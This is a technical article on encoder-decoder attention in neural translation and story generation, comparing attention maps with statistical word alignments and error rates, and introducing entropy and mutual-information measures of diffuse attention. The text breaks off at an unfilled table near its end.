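# Encoder-decoder attention in translation and in open-ended generation, and what diffuse attention says about a model

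## What is encoder-decoder attention, and what is a word alignment?

Encoder-decoder attention, or cross-attention, is the part of a neural text generator that connects the text it reads to the text it writes. Before the network produces each word, attention gives every input position a share between 0 and 1, and the network mixes the input in those proportions. Researchers developed the technique for machine translation in 2014. Laid out as a grid, a translation model's shares look much like a word alignment, which is the set of links between the words of a sentence and the words that translate them. Word alignments come from the older field of statistical translation, and they are defined separately from attention. The likeness depends on the task. In 2018 Fan, Lewis and Dauphin trained a model to write stories from short prompts, and its grid looked similar at every output step.

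### Writing one token at a time

Before a translation model processes text, a preprocessing step splits it into tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The model's vocabulary is the finite list of tokens it can handle. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English-German translation, shared between the two languages.

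The model has two halves. The encoder reads the source text and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the basic model of Vaswani and colleagues). The decoder writes the target text from left to right. At step t its inputs are the encoder's vectors and the target prefix, meaning the output tokens it has already produced, and from these it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. The system picks a token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the computation until it produces a special end-of-sentence token. The probability of a whole translation y of a source text x is then a product of next-token probabilities:

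p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

Training raises this probability for human-written translations. The training data usually doesn't mark which source word corresponds to which target word. The formula also conditions each target word on both the source sentence and the prefix, and the prefix alone can largely determine the next word. After "in spite", the next English word is almost certainly "of", whatever the source sentence was.

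### One attention step

The first neural translators had no attention, and their encoder compressed every source sentence, whether five words or fifty, into a single vector of the same length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. They kept one vector per source word instead, and had the decoder compute a new mix of those vectors for every output word. On an English-French test set, their model scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable model without attention. The gap was most visible on long sentences. One test sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients ended with a phrase about his "status as a health care worker at a hospital", which the model without attention translated as the French for "based on his state of health".

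The step itself begins with a score. A small neural network compares the decoder's state with the encoder's vector for each source position j:

eₜⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sₜ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the encoder's vector for position j, and sₜ₋₁ is the decoder's state just before it produces token t, a vector that summarizes the target prefix. The network learns the numbers in W, U and v during training, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. This version is called additive attention because the formula adds the two transformed vectors.

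Next comes the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights:

αₜⱼ = exp(eₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ)

The exponentials are all positive, so no weight is ever exactly zero, and dividing by their sum makes the weights of the step add up to 1. With three source words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three weights, so we can't tell from the weights whether anything in the source was a good match in absolute terms.

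The weights then serve to mix the encoder's vectors into a context vector:

cₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ hⱼ

Finally, the decoder updates its state using cₜ, its previous state, and the last token it produced, then computes the probabilities for the next token. The procedure repeats for every output token. Stacking the weights from all the steps gives the attention map, with one row per output step and one column per input position.

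A column represents a position more than a word. The encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues reads the sentence forwards and backwards, so each hⱼ contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on word j and the words around it.

### Queries, keys, values and heads

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler scoring functions, among them the plain dot product, which multiplies two vectors component by component and adds up the results. Vaswani and colleagues took up the dot product two years later for the Transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout and has no recurrent component. They also separated two jobs that hⱼ did at once in the 2014 model. Each source position now has a key, which the score uses, and a value vector, which goes into the mix. The decoder supplies a query to compare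 with the keys. Learned matrices produce the keys and values from the encoder's output, and the queries from the decoder's own vectors. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The number dₖ is the length of a key, 64 in their model, so the formula divides every score by 8. This keeps scores from growing with key length. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where almost all the weight sits on one position and the training signal nearly vanishes. Splitting keys from values also affects interpretation, because the weight a position receives is now separate from the content it contributes.

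Each layer of a Transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices and therefore its own weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and passes them through one more matrix. The basic model has eight heads in each of six decoder layers, so it produces 48 encoder-decoder attention maps for a single sentence pair. A single map presented as the Transformer's attention is therefore either one of these or an average of several. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020), for instance, averages over the heads of one layer. The model also contains self-attention, in which the positions of a single text exchange information with each other. In the decoder's self-attention, a mask keeps each position from using later tokens.

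Around every attention operation runs a residual connection. If x is the vector that enters and Sublayer(x) is what the operation computes from it, the output is

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

where LayerNorm rescales the result. In encoder-decoder attention, x is the decoder's own vector, which carries information about the target prefix. The network therefore adds the context vector to what the decoder already has, and a prediction can lean mainly on x at steps where the source has little to offer. Removing the connection changes what attention has to do. The alignment layer in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019) has no such bypass, so it must predict the next word from the mix of source vectors alone, and this encourages it to put the weight on the relevant source words. An ordinary Transformer is under no such pressure.

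### The maps of 2014

Bahdanau and colleagues published four maps of attention weights. One is for an arbitrary sentence, and the other three are for sentences drawn at random from the test sentences that had 10 to 20 words and no words outside the vocabulary. Each map is a grid with the English source along one side and the generated French along the other, shaded from black for a weight of 0 to white for a weight of 1. Most of the bright cells lie on the diagonal because English and French order their words in much the same way. They leave the diagonal where the order differs. For example, the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the bright cells match "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic", and "européenne" with "European".

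"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" gives an example in which the model translated "the man" as "l' homme". When producing "l'", the model gave weight to both "the" and "man". A strict word-for-word alignment would link "l'" only to "the", but the choice among "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows. The paper presents this as a strength of what it calls soft alignment, which can include a word that helps determine the translation without being its counterpart.

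It was natural to read the weights this way. Bahdanau and colleagues put "align and translate" in their paper's title, called the scoring network an "alignment model", and suggested treating αₜⱼ as the probability that target word t is a translation of source word j. Luong and colleagues likewise call each row an "alignment vector". The evidence in 2014, though, was four pictures that agreed with intuition. Bahdanau and colleagues also noted that the alignment in their model is not a latent variable, as it had been in earlier statistical systems.

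### Word alignment in its own tradition

*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) describes how to match words in the French and English proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. It shows an alignment as lines between the words of two sentences. In the pair "And the program has been implemented" and "Le programme a été mis en application", one line joins "program" to "programme", three lines join "implemented" to "mis", "en" and "application", and "And" has no line. *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models* (Och and Ney, 2003) defines an alignment more generally as any set of pairs (j, i), where j is a position in one sentence and i is a position in the other. Six English words and seven French words have 42 possible links, which allow 2⁴², or more than four trillion, possible alignments.

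The parliamentary record contains sentence pairs but no lines. Brown and colleagues therefore treated the alignment as a hidden variable, something that helped to produce the data although nobody observed it. The simplest of their five models, IBM Model 1, tells the following story about how a French sentence f of m words arises from an English sentence e of l words. First choose the length m. Then, for each French position, pick one of the English words with equal probability, or else an extra "empty word" that accounts for French words without a counterpart. Then draw the French word from a table t(f | e), which lists how probable each French word is as a translation of each English one. As the true alignment is unknown, the probability of the French sentence adds up all the possibilities:

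Pr(f | e) = ε / (l + 1)ᵐ × Πⱼ Σᵢ t(fⱼ | eᵢ)

The constant ε stands for the choice of length, Π multiplies over the French positions, and Σ adds over the English words and the empty word.

The table comes out of an iterative procedure, the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with all entries equal. For each French word in each sentence pair it computes how likely each English word is to be the origin, which under Model 1 is

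t(fⱼ | eᵢ) / Σₖ t(fⱼ | eₖ)

It adds up these fractions over the whole corpus, computes a new table from the totals, and repeats until the table stops changing. "Maison" appears wherever "house" does, while "the" also appears in many sentences without "maison", so the probability gradually shifts toward pairing "maison" with "house". The finished model's best alignment links each French word to the English word with the highest value.

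That fraction has the same form as a row of attention weights, since both consist of positive shares that add up to 1. But the fraction contains fⱼ, the word whose origin is in question, whereas the attention score contains only sₜ₋₁, which the decoder computes before token t exists. Model 1 also adds up the predictions that the different links would make, while attention blends the source vectors first and then makes one prediction from the blend. Attention is not a latent variable because its weights are proportions in a mix, not probabilities of possible links.

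Model 1 ignores word order. Its successors added word positions and the number of words that each word tends to produce. GIZA++, Och and Ney's implementation of these models, became the standard tool, and *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) describes it as the state of the art well into the 2010s.

### Scoring an alignment

Researchers evaluate an automatic alignment by comparing it with links that people have drawn. People sometimes disagree about these links, especially for idioms, free translations and function words that one language leaves out. Och and Ney therefore asked annotators to mark unambiguous links as sure (S) and debatable ones as possible (P). Every sure link also counts as possible. When two annotators marked the same text, Och and Ney kept as sure only the links that both had marked as sure, and as possible every link that either had marked as possible.

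The alignment error rate then compares a predicted set of links A with these two sets:

AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|)

The bars count links, and A∩S is the set of links that are in both A and S. Suppose a system predicts 5 links for a sentence with 4 sure links. Of the 5, 3 are sure, and 4 are at least possible. The AER is 1 − (3 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.22. The error comes from one sure link that the system missed and one predicted link that no annotator would accept. Predicting a link that is possible but not sure gives a lower AER than predicting a wrong one. On the Canadian data with 1.47 million sentence pairs, Och and Ney measured an AER of 25.9 percent for Model 1 and 8.7 percent for their best model.

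Alignment error rate (AER) can give the same score to systems that find very different numbers of sure links. Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, compared two imaginary systems that each predict 100 links for a text that has 100 sure links. The first finds 50 sure links and gets the other 50 wrong. The second finds only 25 sure links, plus 50 possible ones. Both have an AER of 0.5, although the second missed three quarters of the sure links. When possible links far outnumber sure ones, a system can improve its score by predicting only a few safe links. Fraser and Marcu recommended dropping AER, but most of the field kept using it. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020), in *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++*, still call it the most common measure.

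### From an attention map to an alignment

An alignment is a relation between two finished texts, whereas an attention row is a step in computing the next token, when half of the target text may not exist yet. An alignment can leave a word unlinked, but the weights in an attention row must sum to 1 even if no source word is relevant. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) makes a similar point about function, that attention arguably does not play the role in a neural translator that word alignment played in a statistical one.

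Human alignment links belong to a particular translation, and the model might generate a different one. Researchers therefore usually compare attention with these links through forced decoding. They feed the decoder the human translation as its prefix, token by token, regardless of which tokens the model ranks highest, and record the attention row at each step. They then link each target word to the source position with the largest weight in its row, though links extracted from a Transformer this way are often poor.

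Forced decoding also causes problems when the model predicts a different word from the one in the human translation. Suppose the human translator opened the sentence with "however", while the model was predicting the subject. The row at that step reflects the model's prediction, but the experimenter assigns it to "however". Zenkel and colleagues regard the weights as unreliable in such cases because they do not depend on the word being aligned. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) describes one workaround, which is to match each row with the token the decoder has just read, because that token is known. Which match is better seems to vary with depth. In an example from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), the decoder has just read "a" and the next word is "student". Heads in the earlier layers put their weight on the source word for "a", and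 heads in the later layers put theirs on the source word for "student". Pairing rows with the wrong words can therefore make the whole map off by one.

AER looks only at the largest weight in each row. To describe the rest of the row, Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, use its entropy:

Hₜ = −Σⱼ αₜⱼ log αₜⱼ

Row entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight and log n, its maximum, when n positions share the weight equally. The row from the softmax example, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, has an entropy of 0.83 in natural logarithms; the maximum for three positions is 1.10. Because the maximum grows with input length, from 2.3 for ten tokens to 3.7 for forty, raw values can't be compared directly between inputs of different lengths. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) applies the same formula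 to Transformers and averages it over all the target tokens of a sentence or corpus.

An average of this kind can miss a map that does not align at all. If every row puts its full weight on the same source word, the entropy is 0 throughout, as low as for a perfect one-to-one alignment. Zenkel and colleagues saw something similar in training after they added a term that rewards links between neighbouring words. Unless they randomly dropped some positions from the attention scores, the network learned to align every target token to the same source token. Attention can therefore be diffuse in two ways, since the weight can be spread out within each row or the rows can all be alike, and entropy detects only the spread within rows.

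## Does attention in translation models really align words?

Attention in translation models only partly aligns words. How well it aligns them depends on the network, the layer, the kind of word, and which output word the experimenter pairs with each row of the attention map. In recurrent models, the source word with the largest weight is often the one an annotator would link to the output word, especially for nouns. In Transformers, averaging over all heads gives poor alignments, but a well-chosen layer can come close to the statistical aligner GIZA++.

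From 2015 onwards, researchers scored attention on whole test sets instead of single maps. Most used the same set, 508 German-English sentence pairs from the European Parliament with hand-drawn links from RWTH Aachen University. Comparing numbers within a study is still safer than comparing them between studies, because the alignment error rate (AER) of GIZA++ on these sentences ranges from 18 to 31 percent, depending on who ran it and how.

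### Recurrent models

Luong and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to score attention on a full test set. They trained several models on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and used forced decoding to extract alignments for the 508 test sentences. The models they scored had alignment error rates between 34 and 39 percent. The Berkeley Aligner, a statistical tool, reached 32 percent after training on the test sentences and a million other pairs.

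The model with 39 percent computed its attention scores from the decoder's state alone, without comparing it to the encoder's vectors. It still came within five points of the best model, which suggests that position accounts for many of the links, since much of a sentence has the same order in English and German. The best single model, at 34 percent, could attend only to source words within ten positions of the current output position. An ensemble of eight models translated better than this one (23.0 BLEU against 20.4), but an ensemble's alignments were no better.

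Koehn and Knowles's *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* compared attention with automatic word alignments instead of human ones. They took the University of Edinburgh's recurrent models for six translation directions and aligned each model's output to the source with fast_align, a quick statistical aligner based on IBM Model 2. Then they counted how often the source word that fast_align matched to an output word also had the largest attention weight.

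| Direction | Match with fast_align | Attention weight on fast_align's links |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |

A mismatch with fast_align does not always count against attention, because fast_align makes many mistakes itself. But the German-English result is too low for those mistakes to explain. In Koehn and Knowles's map for German-English, all the links appear to be off by one position. The model still translated well, and they knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. They regarded German-English as an outlier, though they had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

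Ghader and Monz found a similar spread between two models for a single direction. They trained both on 4.2 million German-English sentence pairs and scored them on the 508 sentences. One model used input feeding, which passes the result of each attention step to the next, giving the decoder some record of the source words it has already used. This model had an AER of 37 percent, while the model without input feeding had an AER of 60 percent. GIZA++ had an AER of 31 percent. Recurrent attention can therefore align reasonably well or quite badly, depending on an architectural detail that isn't directly connected with alignment.

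### Nouns and verbs

The model with input feeding also translated better, at 27.2 BLEU on these sentences against 23.9. It would be natural to conclude that closer alignment makes for better translation. Ghader and Monz checked this word by word, using a quantity they call attention loss:

Lₜ = −Σⱼ gₜⱼ log αₜⱼ

Here αₜⱼ is the attention weight of source word j at step t, and gₜⱼ is the human alignment in the same format. If the annotators linked target word t to two source words, each has a g of one half and all the others have 0. The loss is small when the linked words hold most of the weight. For each part of speech, Ghader and Monz then computed the rank correlation between this loss and the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the correct word a low probability.

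Nouns had the lowest attention loss on average, and verbs had almost twice as much. Verbs do not have many more counterparts, since the annotators linked a verb to 1.2 source words on average and a noun to 1.1. The share of weight on the linked source words varied widely:

| Target word | Weight on linked source words |
|---|---|
| Numerals | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Adjectives | 66% |
| Adverbs | 50% |
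| Verbs | 49% |
| Determiners | 45% |
| Pronouns | 45% |
| Particles ("off", "up") | 36% |
| All words | 54% |

Yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns. The two losses were also less correlated for verbs, so attention's agreement with the human alignment was a poor guide to whether the model would predict a verb correctly, though a better guide for nouns.

For verbs, about 16 percent of the attention weight outside the human links went to adverbs and negation, and about 9 percent each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects. Ghader and Monz conclude that a model needs to attend to these words to translate a verb. This is plausible, because a verb's form and meaning depend on its subject and object, but the correlation doesn't establish it. They did not test whether removing this weight made the predictions worse, and verbs may be easier to predict for some other reason, such as a target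 prefix that already narrows the choice. Punctuation received another 14 percent of the weight outside the human links for verbs and 16 percent for nouns, and it is unclear how attending to punctuation would help translate a noun.

Their result fits some earlier experiments in training attention to imitate statistical alignments. In one of these, as Ghader and Monz describe it, the training improved translation a good deal for e-commerce text, which is full of rare product names, but did little or nothing for common domains. This is roughly what one would expect if alignment matters mostly for nouns.

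### Averaging over heads and layers

A Transformer has dozens of attention maps, so getting a single alignment from it means choosing or combining them. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* used the simplest option as a baseline, averaging all heads in all layers of a model with three decoder layers. The alignment error rate (AER) was 66.5 percent from German to English, 57.0 percent from English to German, 48.2 percent from French to English and 45.7 percent from Romanian to English. GIZA++ had error rates between 8 and 32 percent on the same material.

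Researchers often merge the alignments of two models that translate in opposite directions, keeping the links that appear in both and adding some neighbouring ones. Merging helped, but the German-English AER was still 50.9 percent. In the paper's sample sentence, most of the weight in the average map is on the final full stop, so at least some of these errors come from attention to tokens at the end of the sentence.

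Alignment quality differs greatly between layers. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) averaged the attention heads within each layer of a six-layer decoder. In the first three layers, the alignment error rate (AER) was above 70 percent for all three language pairs. The fifth layer had the lowest AER, at 32.6 percent for German-English, 33.4 percent for Romanian-English and 17.0 percent for English-French, compared with 18.9, 27.0 and 5.5 percent for GIZA++. In the sixth layer the AER rose again, to 56.3 percent for German-English. Garg and colleagues suggested that the lower layers build a representation of the target prefix, and that the upper layers then retrieve the relevant information from the source.

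The fifth layer does not align words well in every Transformer, however. Garg and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 213 million parameters instead of 60 million, on 5.2 million sentence pairs. Its penultimate layer had an AER of 66.8 percent from German to English, about twice that of the small model on the same test set. From English to German, the AER was lowest in the fifth pass through the data, at 42.7 percent, and had risen to 66.5 percent by the end of training. Further training on translation seems to have made this layer's alignments worse, although the model's translations were close to the state of the art at the time.

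### The weights come before the word

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) pointed out in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* that a decoder computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word. An English translation of the German sentence "Gestern kam der Minister" (literally "yesterday came the minister") could begin with "Yesterday", which aligns with "Gestern", or with "The", which aligns with "der". Each head has only one row of weights at the first step, and that row is the same whichever word follows, so it cannot be the right alignment for both.

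How much this matters depends on how predictable the next word is. If the model is nearly certain to start with "Yesterday", its attention may well fall on "Gestern". Forced decoding makes the problem worse, so Ding and colleagues also let their models translate freely and scored the attention against automatic alignments of the output. From German to English, the AER of a convolutional model (a network that processes words in small neighbouring groups) was 38.5 percent under forced decoding and 27.4 percent in free translation, compared with 42.8 and 33.6 percent for a recurrent model and 53.4 and 50.2 percent for a Transformer. The two settings use different reference links, so the comparison is rough, but unexpected words appear to explain little of the Transformer's alignment error.

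A score that depends on the output word avoids the timing problem. Ding and colleagues used saliency, a form of attribution based on gradients:

ψ(j, t) = ∂p(yₜ)/∂wⱼ · wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the vector for source word j as it enters the encoder, and p(yₜ) is the probability of the output word yₜ. The gradient measures how p(yₜ) changes when wⱼ changes slightly. Because the formula includes yₜ, "Yesterday" and "The" get different scores even at the same step. The sign also matters, because a source word can make an output word less likely. In one of the paper's examples, the German word "nur" ("only") has a strongly negative score for the English word "should", and a good alignment would not link the two.

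Plain gradients are noisy. For the Transformer, they gave an AER of 77.7 percent from German to English, much worse than attention. Averaging the gradients over 30 copies of the input, each with a little random noise, lowered this to 36.4 percent. The same method gave 31.4 percent for the recurrent model and 27.3 percent for the convolutional model. With this averaging, saliency aligned words better than attention in all three networks.

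The Transformer comparison is somewhat biased against attention. Ding and colleagues took the attention weights from the final layer, which Garg and colleagues found to be much worse at aligning words than the layer below it. Ding and colleagues also used the Transformer to adjust the noise settings on 30 of the test sentences.

Ding and colleagues' recurrent model trailed GIZA++ by much more than the better of Ghader and Monz's models had. Ding and colleagues attributed this to subword tokens, which Ghader and Monz had avoided. That may be part of the reason, but much of the wider gap is due to GIZA++ doing about ten points better in Ding and colleagues' comparison than in Ghader and Monz's.

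Ding and colleagues also measured row entropy, which was 2.09 for the convolutional model, 1.75 for the recurrent one and 1.73 for the Transformer. The Transformer thus had the most concentrated attention but the worst alignments, so much of its weight was on the wrong words.

### Reading each row one step later

In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen and colleagues tested the workaround of taking the alignment of word t from the attention row at step t + 1, when the decoder reads word t as input. This method uses only attention weights, without changing the model.

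The effect depends on the layer. The table compares German-English results from Garg and colleagues with those from Chen and colleagues. Garg and colleagues paired each attention row with the word about to be generated. The two models differ in size and training, so the pattern across layers matters more than the individual numbers.

| Decoder layer | AER, row paired with the next word (Garg and colleagues) | AER, row paired with the word just read (Chen and colleagues) |
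|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 80.5% |
| 6 | 56.3% | 81.5% |

The lower layers had looked useless, but they align the previous word rather well. This helps to explain why averaging over all layers works so badly, since the average mixes alignments for one word with alignments for the next.

Within a single model, the change lowered the German-to-English AER from 33.3 percent (fifth layer, next word) to 20.9 percent (third layer, word just read). After merging both directions, it was 17.9 percent, almost the same as GIZA++ at 17.8 percent. For French-English, the merged AER was 6.6 percent for attention and 6.1 percent for GIZA++. For Romanian-English, attention did better, at 23.9 percent against 26.0. Attention was also fairly close to GIZA++ for Chinese-English, a more distant pair, at 20.2 percent against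 18.5.

Chen and colleagues picked the layer for which the two translation directions agreed best with each other, so they did not need human links to choose it. It was the third layer for every language pair.

Researchers trained small networks to recover words from the decoder's vectors. The networks recovered the word the decoder had just read more than 98 percent of the time in every layer, and the next word 83.5 percent of the time in the best layer. In the decoder's lowest layers, then, a vector mainly represents the word just read.

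In a 2015 footnote, Luong and colleagues had already mentioned pairing each row with the input word for those of their models that compare the decoder's state with the source. Koehn and Knowles's German-English map may also be a good map paired with the wrong words, but their other five directions gave good results under the usual pairing, and it is unclear why this one would differ.

An alignment of this kind also can't explain why the model chose word t, because the row at step t + 1 did not exist when the model made that choice. It shows that the network can locate the source of a word it has already produced. Perhaps this helps the decoder keep its place in the source sentence, but an AER can't confirm that.

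### Training and searching for better alignments

Other researchers obtained low error rates by changing the model or its weights. Their results are sometimes better than GIZA++'s, but not all of them are evidence of what ordinary attention does.

Garg and colleagues trained one head to align. They picked an arbitrary head in the penultimate layer and added a second term to the training objective:

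L = L(translation) + λ L(alignment)

The alignment term is essentially the attention loss Ghader and Monz measured, averaged over the target words, with a weight λ of 0.05. The training labels were links from the fifth-layer average of an ordinary Transformer. The supervised head reached an AER of 25.4 percent for German-English, lower than that of the labels it learned from. When the head could see the whole target sentence during alignment, the AER fell to 20.2 percent. With GIZA++ links as labels, it was 16.0 percent, lower than that of GIZA++ itself.

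In the large model, whose penultimate layer had aligned words badly, a head trained on GIZA++ links had an AER of 17.5 percent from German to English. BLEU was 33.1 both with and without the trained head. An attention map can evidently go from hardly aligning words to aligning them well with no change in translation quality, so poor alignment is weak evidence that a model translates poorly.

This experiment is also the closest these studies come to a finding about individual heads. Garg and colleagues treat the heads of a layer as interchangeable because nothing in the architecture distinguishes them before training. Like Chen and colleagues, they report averages over a layer, which could come from eight heads that each align moderately well or from a few that align very well.

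Zenkel and colleagues searched for the attention weights directly, starting from the alignment layer of their 2019 model. For each pair of sentences, they froze the network and used gradient descent to adjust only the attention weights, making the observed translation more probable. This avoids the timing problem because the target word is already known during the search. In the 2020 version, one set of weights had to work for two models, one for each translation direction, and a further term favoured links between neighbouring words.

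The search gave a German-English AER of 17.9 percent. Zenkel and colleagues then used its links to train an alignment layer that sees the whole target sentence, and merged both directions as usual. This gave an AER of 16.3 percent for German-English, 5.0 percent for English-French and 23.4 percent for Romanian-English, compared with 18.7, 5.5 and 26.5 percent for GIZA++. Theirs was the first neural aligner to beat GIZA++ on all three pairs without learning from a statistical aligner's output. The result shows that a translation model's vectors contain enough information to align words accurately. But the translation model never used the alignment layer's weights to translate, so the result has little bearing on the model's own attention maps.

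*On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) reported that attention hardly captures word alignment in some models, and proposed two alternatives. One trains an explicit alignment model. The other, prediction difference, masks one source word at a time and measures how much the probability of the output word changes. Chen and colleagues later ran prediction difference on their own Transformer and got a merged AER of 34.4 percent for German-English. Attention from the fifth layer got 28.1 percent on the same test, even with the usual pairing of rows and words. Methods that bypass attention are therefore not necessarily better at aligning words, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the attention baseline uses a sensible layer.

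Li and colleagues also found that alignments were good for words that a model predicts mainly from the source and much worse for words that it predicts mainly from the target prefix. This distinction applies across parts of speech and may explain some of the differences between them, since numerals and names have to come from the source while particles often follow from the words before them. Li and colleagues also found that alignment errors are likely to lead to translation errors. This seems to conflict with what Ghader and Monz found for verbs, but Li and colleagues used alignments from their own methods, while Ghader and Monz used attention weights, which can be high for a word that has little effect on the prediction.

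## What does attention do when a model writes a story from a prompt?

Attention seems to do much the same thing at every step of a story. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained a model on prompts and stories from an online forum and found that the rows of its attention map looked alike, with most of the weight on a few salient words of the prompt. They reported this in a single sentence, without a measurement, and nobody appears to have checked it on a better story model. Studies of story endings, dialogue and summaries suggest roughly where those tasks fall between this pattern and the one in translation.

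### Prompts and stories

Fan and colleagues took their data from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where some users post story ideas and others write stories in reply. Three years of posts yielded 303,358 stories, each paired with its prompt. The average prompt has 28.4 words and the average story 734.5, or about 26 story words for every prompt word. Several people may answer the same prompt, and each story must be inspired by it but need not meet every requirement.

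One prompt in the data is "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest". Its story opens with a light breeze and the smell of dust and old stone, and then the Warrior leads the way over a low embankment. An annotator could link "Warrior" in the story to "Warrior" in the prompt, but "breeze" and "dust" have no counterpart there. Most story words have no correct link, so an alignment error rate would mean little here.

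### Two models in one

The story model is convolutional, so it can process a long text in parallel during training. Each decoder layer attends separately to the encoder's representation of the prompt. The decoder also has self-attention, which lets it use words from much earlier in the story.

Fan and colleagues found that models of this kind, trained in the usual way, wrote stories with little connection to their prompts. They suspected that nearby story words are simply much easier to learn from than the subtle link between a story and its prompt. To strengthen that link, they trained two models one after the other and joined them, a method they call fusion. They trained the first model normally and then froze it. The second model trained with access to the first one's hidden states, through a gate:

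gₜ = σ(W [aₜ ; bₜ] + c)

hₜ = gₜ ∘ [aₜ ; bₜ]

Here aₜ is the hidden state of the second model at step t, bₜ is that of the frozen model, and the semicolon joins them end to end. W and c are learned parameters. The function σ maps each component to a number between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies component by component, so the gate controls how much of each model's hidden state reaches the final layers. Because the frozen model already predicts common words and punctuation, the second model can improve the result mainly by learning what the frozen model missed. In a sample story for the prompt "Gates of Hell", the gates gave more weight to the second model for words closely related to the prompt and to the frozen model for generic words.

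Fusion lowered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, only slightly. A perplexity of 37 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely words. The fused model had a test perplexity of 36.6, compared with 37.9 for a single model and 36.9 for an ensemble of two. A language model that was not given the prompt had 51.2.

The difference was clearer to human readers. Fan and colleagues asked judges to match three generated stories, shown in shuffled order, to the three prompts behind them. They tested 105 stories per model, with 15 judges for each question. Fusion improved the judges' accuracy by 7%, whereas the ensemble did no better than a single model. The fused model also did as well as a baseline that retrieved the human story written for the most similar prompt in the training data.

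### The observation

Fan and colleagues discuss attention in one short paragraph near the end of their paper. They write that in translation, each decoder step tends to attend to a different source word, while in the fused model, the attention maps look similar from step to step and focus mainly on salient prompt words. They add that the decoder's self-attention could reach far back into the story but focused on the recent past at many steps.

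The paragraph contains no numbers or pictures of attention maps. It also omits how many stories were examined, how salient words were chosen, and which layers were inspected. The choice of layers matters because the two halves of the fused model have 13 decoder layers in total, which may differ as much as the layers of a translation Transformer do. The observation still has some value because Fan and colleagues built the model and inspected its attention themselves. But it is an informal description of one unusual model, and "similar" could mean anything from nearly identical rows to loosely alike ones.

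### Two kinds of diffuse attention

Three invented maps show how rows that are all alike differ from rows that spread their weight evenly. Each map has four output steps and four source words, and each cell below gives the weights of one row.

| Step | Aligned map | Fixed map | Flat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
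| 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

With logarithms to base 2, which give entropy in bits, a row with one weight of 0.85 and three of 0.05 has an entropy of

−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits

(This equals the largest weight by coincidence.) The aligned and fixed maps therefore have the same mean row entropy, and only the flat map differs, at 2 bits.

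To tell the aligned map from the fixed one, we need a measure that compares rows with each other. One such measure is the mutual information between step and position:

I = H(ᾱ) − (1/m) Σₜ Hₜ

Here m is the number of steps, Hₜ is the entropy of row t, and H(ᾱ) is the entropy of the average row. Suppose someone picks a step at random and then picks a source word with the probabilities in that step's row. The mutual information is how much knowing the step helps, on average, in guessing the word. If all the rows are the same, knowing the step doesn't help.

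| Map | Mean row entropy | Entropy of the average row | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
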